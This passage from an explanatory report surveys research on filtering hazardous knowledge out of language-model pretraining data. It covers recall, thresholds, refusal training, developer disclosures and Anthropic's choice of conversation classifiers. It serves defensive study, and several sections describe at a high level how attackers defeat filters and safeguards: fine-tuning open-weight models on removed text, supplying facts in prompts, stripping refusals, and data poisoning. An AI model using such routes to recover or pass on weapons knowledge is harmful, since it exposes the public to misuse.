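For the largest models, *S* was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal, so an unfiltered model could match them on medical text with about 1/30 or less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. At medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters when trained with document filtering, or 22 million when trained with token removal.

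The estimate of a 7,000-fold slowdown calls for some caution. The smallest model in the scaling experiments had 61 million parameters and took about 1/890 of the compute of the largest. Unless the experiments also included smaller unfiltered models, the estimate extends the curve beyond the data. Even an 890-fold slowdown would be far larger than a 30-fold one.

Loss on medical text is also a somewhat biased measure in favour of token filtering, because token filtering withholds the training signal that this loss measures. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the largest models to answer questions. Document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored close to chance on the two medical exams. Neither did noticeably worse on other subjects, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

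Open-ended questions separated the two methods better. Rathi and Radford used HealthSearchQA, a set of commonly searched health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made answers far less likely to be correct (they give a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another), while document filtering had a milder effect. In one of their examples, the question was how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model named contaminated food and the right bacterium. The document-filtered model also named food but listed the wrong organisms. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document filter seems to have left enough passing mentions for a model to connect botulism with food.

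Glarou and Jaggi reimplemented token removal as a baseline in *DETER*. In their models with 521 million parameters, hiding 15% of tokens raised the loss on medical questions by 2.61, compared with 1.37 for a document filter that removed 20% of the text. But it also raised the loss on biology questions more, by 0.72 compared with 0.40. The ratio of medical to biological damage was almost the same for both methods (3.6 and 3.4), and at a billion parameters the ratios were 3.0 and 2.9. This suggests a smaller advantage for token removal than Rathi and Radford found, though it doesn't contradict their result, because they compared filters that did equal damage to medicine.

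### Short passages in harmless documents

When a harmless document contains a few hazardous sentences, a document filter must either discard the harmless text with them or leave them in. A model can learn from fragments scattered across many documents. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 acquired some basic French from English pages that happened to quote French phrases.

The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of FineWeb-Edu documents. In 37% of documents, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the autoencoder's labels.

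These figures put a rough ceiling on the document filter's recall, counted in tokens. If documents are of equal length, the flagged ones hold medical text equal to 0.18 × 0.5 = 9% of the corpus. At least 19% of documents escaped the filter although more than a tenth of their text was medical, and they hold another 1.9% or more. The filter therefore caught at most

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1.9} \approx 83\%$$

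of the medical tokens, despite an F1 above 0.9 on documents. It also removed an equal amount of non-medical text along with them.

The ceiling depends on the token labels, which have an error rate of 11%. Those errors alone could put false medical labels on many harmless pages, so the true amount of stray medical text is probably lower. But the evaluations of the earlier pipelines would miss the same kind of loss, because O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured recall on documents that were hazardous as a whole.

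Splitting documents into chunks, as O'Brien and colleagues did, makes a short passage easier to find, but the filter still discards the rest of the document. A developer could keep the rest by removing only the flagged chunk. Token labels allow more precise removal within the chunk and require little extra computation, since the network has to process every token in either case. However, a token filter placed after a blocklist that requires two listed terms would never process a document containing only one.

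### What wrong labels cost

To measure the effect of errors, Rathi and Radford flipped the labels from their best token classifier at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier agrees with the autoencoder's labels on a share *a* of tokens, and each label flips with probability *r*, the new error rate is

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a) = 0.11 + 0.78r$$

for *a* = 0.89. Flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and it returns one in twenty of the flagged tokens to training.

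As labelling errors increased, the slowdown on medicine fell steeply at first and then levelled off, following a power law. A few percentage points of extra error did the most harm when the labels were still accurate, so slightly improving a poor classifier may achieve little.

Random flips leave a few tokens from every medical topic in the corpus, but a real classifier tends to miss whole kinds of text, such as text about a disease with an unusual name. A model can then learn the missed topic almost completely, instead of a little about every topic, and this would barely change an average over all medical text. Systematic errors like these are probably worse than random ones when the aim is to remove weapons knowledge.

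Rathi and Radford also studied errors that come from the labeller. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled only whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels did only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, and the models trained on the text they filtered also did only slightly worse. A developer could therefore build a token filter without a suitable sparse autoencoder.

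In another experiment, a weak classifier built on a pair of 13-million-parameter networks labelled the training data for a strong one built on the 224-million-parameter pair. The strong classifier was better than the weak one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying documents. This may be because errors average out more easily over millions of tokens than over tens of thousands of documents.

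The document result is a problem for pipelines in which one model labels another's training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on web documents labelled by Llama 3.3. If Llama mislabelled some kind of page, a better classifier would not necessarily have corrected the error. However, their classifier was fine-tuned rather than linear, so it might have behaved differently.

### The best F1 or the highest recall

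Rathi and Radford argue that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold far enough. Such a filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left.

They tested this by varying the share of tokens that loss masking excluded. If about a tenth of the corpus is medical, a filter that excludes 3% of tokens can't catch more than 30% of the medical ones. A filter that excludes 50% could catch all of them, but would also exclude at least 44% of everything else. More aggressive filters gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as models grew, but they also made the models worse at everything. The experiment used the best classifier at different thresholds, so it isn't direct evidence that more aggressive filtering can compensate for a weak classifier.

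Glarou and Jaggi come closer to such a test in *DETER*. Their simple document classifier embeds a document's chunks with a general-purpose embedding model, averages the embeddings and applies logistic regression. Its F1 was only 0.78. At the threshold that maximised F1, 15% of medical documents would have stayed in the corpus, so they lowered the threshold until the filter removed 20% of all tokens. It then caught 99% of medical documents, with a precision of 0.45.

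They also used a much stricter threshold to pick clear examples of medical text for their suppression method. The three settings imply that about 9% of the documents were medical. For a million documents of equal length, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Medical documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of tokens | 51% | 94% | 45,000 | 3,000 |
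| Highest F1 | 85% | about 72% | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| Top 20% of tokens | 99% | 45% | 900 | 110,000 |

Moving from the F1 threshold to the recall-first one removes about 13,000 more medical documents and 80,000 more harmless ones, or about six harmless documents for each extra medical one. This lowers F1 from 0.78 to 0.62 but cuts the number of medical documents that remain by a factor of 15. For a developer who cares mainly about what the model could still learn, that reduction matters more than the F1 score. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold for the same reason.

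The recall figure is also more trustworthy than most in this field because Glarou and Jaggi drew their initial 50,000 documents at random from the corpus, with no earlier filter selecting them. O'Brien and colleagues had no such sample for their blocklist. A random sample works here because about 4,500 of the 50,000 documents would be medical, whereas only about 50 would be hazardous if hazardous text were as rare as in the invented corpus.

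However, the labels came from Qwen3-30B, an open language model, so the 99% measures agreement with Qwen. On 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi labelled by hand, Qwen's F1 was 0.89. If those 300 were also a random sample, only about 27 were medical, so that score is rather uncertain.

The harm from the lower threshold is harder to judge from the results. After filtering, the models were slightly better at predicting general text, but the general test set contained only documents that the filter would have kept, so it left out the kind of harmless document that the filter removed by mistake. The biology questions are a better guide. Across four model sizes, filtering raised the loss on them by 0.30 to 0.49, compared with 1.24 to 1.39 on medical questions. Some of the increase on biology questions was unavoidable, because biology exams overlap with medicine, and some must have come from the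 false positives.

### What a model learns from the text a filter misses

The documents a filter misses matter only because of what the model learns from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues tested this using children's stories in English and machine-translated Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. Because they knew which stories were Spanish, they could control how many the filter missed. In a model with 64 million parameters, ability in Spanish returned quickly when the filter missed even a small share of them.

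Their own method, which confines what the model learns from flagged text to parameters that developers later delete, gives an idea of how good a filter would have to be. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The whole Spanish collection had 718 million tokens. To do equally well, a filter could miss at most

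$$\frac{965{,}000}{718{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.13\%$$

of the Spanish text, which means a recall of 99.87%. None of the hazard filters in earlier sections has come close to demonstrating that.

A language may be an extreme case of how much a model can learn from a small sample, because the grammar and vocabulary in every Spanish sentence help with every other Spanish sentence. A missed paper on one toxin helps little with another, but it can still reveal facts about its own toxin. An average score would then rise only slightly, even though the model had learned something dangerous.

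Shilov and colleagues also compared a weak and a strict filter on English Wikipedia, using a model with 254 million parameters. The weak filter removed articles whose main topic was biology, 3.7% of the text. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the subjects most likely to contain biology. The table gives the change in the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text as well as the filtered model did.

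| Filter | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |

The general subjects gained because every model trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the removed ones. On biology, the reductions correspond to slowdowns of about 20 and 25, similar to the 30 that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering. The strict filter reduced biology performance only slightly more, but caused a heavy loss in neighbouring subjects. Extending a filter to whole related fields looks like a poor way to raise recall, at least with topic labels this coarse. Lowering the threshold of a classifier that scores each document, as Glarou and Jaggi did, is more selective.

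The strict filter didn't add much protection against later fine-tuning either. An attacker had to train the weakly filtered model on 85 million tokens of biology, and the strictly filtered one on 92 million, to match the unfiltered model. Both amounts are smaller than the about 137 million tokens the weak filter had removed.

In *DETER*, a filtered model with a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on text after training on only 100,000 tokens from PubMed. This is probably mainly because the unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so an attacker who trains directly on PubMed papers can quickly match it by learning how such papers are written. When the 521-million-parameter filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart on text, it was still no better at medical questions than before the attack (its loss on them was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared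 with 1.37 before). Loss on text can therefore recover well before medical knowledge does, and estimates of how long filtering lasts depend heavily on which one is measured.

Text that a model trains on before filtering starts has the same effect as text that the filter misses. When Rathi and Radford delayed the filter until 40% of the way through training, filtering became about ten times less effective. A developer can't make up for training on an unfiltered corpus by filtering only the later, more specialised text.

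### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

Developers will usually want a filtered model to also refuse dangerous questions. Li and colleagues' results on toxicity raised the worry that a model must be trained on harmful text to recognise it.

To test this for knowledge, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to answer HealthSearchQA questions with a one-sentence refusal and to respond normally to general instructions from Alpaca, from which they had removed medical questions. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets, with three training runs per model.

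The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and almost never refused general instructions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused general instructions almost as often as health questions. It distinguished the two better when Rathi and Radford trained it to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, but it was still slightly worse than the unfiltered model.

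Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to detect unfamiliar text. A model trained with token removal has seen very little medical language, so medical questions are unfamiliar to it. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, which would explain why the result is different for toxicity. Their tests with simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations support this explanation. The classifiers could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could thus teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse one branch of medicine while discussing another.

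The poor result with document removal is more relevant to current hazard filters, because O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues removed whole documents. The experiment also leaves out the most difficult cases. After biosecurity filtering, a model should refuse questions about weapons and still answer questions about ordinary biology, but the harmless set here consisted of general instructions. None of the questions came with a pasted document that supplied the missing facts.

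### Larger models and rarer hazards

Researchers don't yet know whether filtering becomes more or less effective in much larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering to become less effective because of research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant documents in the training text. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of the hazardous documents a filter misses, a filter with fixed recall becomes less effective with scale, because it misses more documents in a larger corpus. But planted documents usually teach a simple response to a trigger, which may be much easier to learn than a body of science. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend they found could reverse once models can learn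 from a handful of examples.

A growing slowdown also would not mean that large filtered models lack medical knowledge. In a training run of 10²⁶ operations with a slowdown of 7,000, the filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations, a little under half of what O'Brien and colleagues used for one of their models. With the slowdown of 30 from document filtering, the equivalent would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a hundred times what they used. The slowdown would have to keep growing with scale for the filtered model to stay at the level of a small model.

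Choosing a threshold is much harder for weapons text than for medical text because weapons text is rarer. At the recall-first threshold, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless documents. In the invented corpus, where one document in a thousand is hazardous, a classifier with the same error rates would remove 48 million harmless documents to catch 396,000 hazardous ones, a precision of 0.8%. At the F1 threshold, with about 3% of harmless documents wrongly flagged, precision would be only 2.5%. A real hazard classifier should do better, because most web pages resemble weapons text less than they resemble medical text. Still, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier reached 45% precision at 99% recall partly because medical text was so common in their corpus.

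Labels may also be harder to get for a frontier model. Gemma 2 9B and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the data for models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and both had far more medical knowledge than those models. A developer training a frontier model has no stronger model to use. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Similarly, a page on general chemistry could contain information useful for making a weapon without mentioning weapons, and a classifier trained to recognise text about weapons would let it through at any reasonable threshold.

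## What developers disclose about filters on released models

Companies say much less about the filters on models they release than researchers said about the experiments in the last three sections, which came with enough figures to check. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (August 2025). She said they had the resources for such experiments, but competition and worries about copyright kept them from describing their pretraining. Companies have since described a few more filters, though mostly by naming the text they wanted to remove.

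### Four released models

In 2023, OpenAI said it combined a word list with classifiers to remove erotic text from GPT-4's pretraining data. It did not say whether it used them as a cascade or in parallel, though parallel flagging would catch more of the targeted text. OpenAI's description is easy to miss because Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey recorded no harm filter for GPT-4.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to the model card, as quoted by Fortune, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own servers and can protect it in other ways, so a filter threshold that suits GPT-4o may be too lenient for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

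*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. There are at least two possible reasons. The filter may have missed too many hazardous documents, or it may have caught nearly all of them while the model learned enough from ordinary biology texts. A better filter would help mainly in the first case. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing the filter's recall. OpenAI did more than most developers in another respect, since gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model for which the paper found reports of adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

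Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a more recent open-weight model, covers safety filtering in one paragraph. The company removed duplicates and "not safe for work" text, and scrubbed sensitive personal data. It says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's corpus had no separate filter for weapons text.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. To limit the model's hacking ability, the company said, it had removed cyber-related material from the training corpus and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software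 vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

| Model | Text targeted | Kind of filter | Arrangement of stages | Share removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Erotic text | Word list and classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful text, especially on biosecurity | CBRN filters reused from GPT-4o | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
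| Beam (2026) | "Not safe for work" text, personal data, duplicates | "Automated filtering" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Cyber-related text and practice tasks | Not in press reports | Not in press reports | Not in press reports | Not in press reports |

Moonshot published a comparison of its released model with an unfiltered version. Filtering raised the failure rate on its hacking test from 9.5% to 19%, so the released model still succeeded about 90% as often as the unfiltered one. Even after filtering, it did better on the test than its predecessor.

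The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering text, because Moonshot also changed the practice tasks. It is also unclear which text the filter covered. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* states that material was removed from the practice tasks and from the mid-training data, a later and more specialised part of the corpus. If Moonshot didn't filter the main pretraining corpus, one would expect a modest result, because Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its effect when they started it later in training. Moonshot also deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, which hacking largely relies on.

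### What it would take to report recall

Reflection AI measured its quality filters much more carefully than its safety filter. It had a language model score a random sample of thousands of documents in each subject area from 0 to 4. It then calculated the efficiency of each proposed filter *F* as the rise in the average score divided by the share of text removed:

$$e(F) = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{q}_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

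Here $\bar{q}$ is the average score, weighted by document length, and *r* is the share of tokens the filter removes. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The company also found that a standard set of web filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens its new filters kept in mathematics, code and science web data, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all.

Saving that text presumably made Beam better at science, but it also makes the lack of a hazard filter matter more. Beam trained on its science and technical text 2.1 times on average, so it would typically have trained on a hazardous paper in that collection twice.

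The same method can measure a hazard filter, although the sample has to be much larger. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a sample of 5,000 contains about five. A sample of a million would contain about 1,000, enough to estimate a recall of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the language model labelling the sample also flagged one harmless document in a thousand by mistake, experts would have about 2,000 documents to check, which would take roughly 33 hours at a minute each. As with Llama's labels, the estimate would leave out any hazardous documents the labelling model missed.

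Filtering out hazardous biology would take very little compute compared with Beam's training run. Reflection AI counts six operations per active parameter for each training token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. If documents average 1,200 tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*, a 70-billion-parameter model could label a million of them with 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.005% of that total. Running a 400-million-parameter classifier over all 13.7 trillion unique tokens in Beam's training mixture would take about 0.3%. Reflection AI had already run three small classifiers over 97 billion web documents to sort them by subject, so adding one for hazardous biology would have been little extra work.

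Compute is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to leave out these details. Secrecy is a better reason, but only for some of them. A full blocklist could point readers towards hazardous material, and a list of filtered sources might expose a company to copyright claims. A developer could report the share of text removed and the filter's recall on a random sample without revealing the blocklist or the sources.

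Reflection AI and Moonshot also judge their models against other models, which gives them less reason to measure a filter's effect. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological and chemical weapons as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model could meet either standard and still contain extensive knowledge of weapons or hacking if competing models do too.

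### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against pretraining filters as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because, as O'Brien and colleagues recount, the company "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons.

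Wei acknowledged that filtering is attractive because a model without knowledge of how to make weapons poses less risk if users trick it or thieves steal its weights. But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the model's abilities in those areas changed little. Removing text more broadly had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but that the filter would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools such as web search. Anthropic had also tried filtering data relevant to that ability, but did not find the results reassuring enough.

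The company relies instead on classifiers that screen conversations. It can update these when users find a new way around them, whereas changing a pretraining filter means training a new model.

Wei's account may be compatible with the favourable results that Chen and colleagues published a few months earlier, although it appears to conflict with them. Those results were based on a drop of only 2.9 percentage points in accuracy on hazardous questions, which others could reasonably call small. Wei gave no figures, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether he was describing the same experiments or later ones.

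O'Brien replied that such accounts are useful but that researchers need more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had tried a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages, how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with the loss of related harmless knowledge, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In his own project, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

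How to interpret Wei's result depends largely on the pipeline. As with gpt-oss, small effects could mean that the filter had low recall or that the model learned the material from related science. Wei's conclusion about the harm to science depends on the second explanation. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment gives it some support, because their broader filter badly damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The results from O'Brien's 6.9-billion-parameter models are evidence against it, but those models are far smaller than the ones Wei was discussing.

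O'Brien also suggested a way to reduce the drawbacks of filtering. A company could pretrain one model on filtered text and then make two versions of it. The general version, for more than 99% of users, would keep its limited knowledge of dangerous subjects. The company would train the other version further on the removed text and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. This would work best if few people need the advanced knowledge. The company would also have to protect a second model from theft, and the approach would not help much if the general version can find the missing material on the web.

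It is unclear how well a model can search for information on a subject that was filtered from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues put the hazardous facts in the prompt, but in a real attack the model would first have to find the right documents and judge which to trust. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may well be true of language models. Researchers had not yet tested this directly in large models. If so, a filter would still slow down an attacker who relies on the model to do the research.

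A company that already screens every conversation might gain little from filtering pretraining data, because the screen can catch hazardous text whether the model learned it in training or just looked it up. The filter would matter mainly if the screen failed or someone stole the weights, which is rare but could be the most serious case.

### Models that anyone can download

The argument is different for open-weight models, because users can switch the screen off. They can also remove the model's trained refusals, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. In his reply to Wei, O'Brien argued that developers of such models still need ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, even if Anthropic can do without them.

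By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had become less optimistic about filtering. He wrote that it is insufficient on its own for open-weight models, since attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* contains both findings, but he worried that it had painted "a too rosy picture" by emphasising what filtering could do. He had previously discounted attacks that use search tools, because a person with a search tool could read the documents without a model's help. He changed his mind because he knows how to program, yet still benefits enormously from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker might similarly want a model to do work, and removing facts from the training data does little to prevent that.

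O'Brien now thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve. He wants developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning dangerous material after release or from reasoning about it in a prompt. He also cited Moonshot as a case where the headlines were more impressive than the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even where a model withstands thousands of steps of a fine-tuning attack, running them may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

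Developers of open-weight models also can't correct a filter's mistakes after release. If Anthropic discovered that a filter had missed a whole class of documents, it could update its screening the same week. OpenAI could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, which has had more than three million downloads a month. A developer could leave time for corrections by first offering the model only through its own servers, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Outside experts could use that period to test the model for hazardous knowledge. To tell whether the filter caused a gap in that knowledge, they would also need an unfiltered version for comparison and some access to the text the filter had passed.
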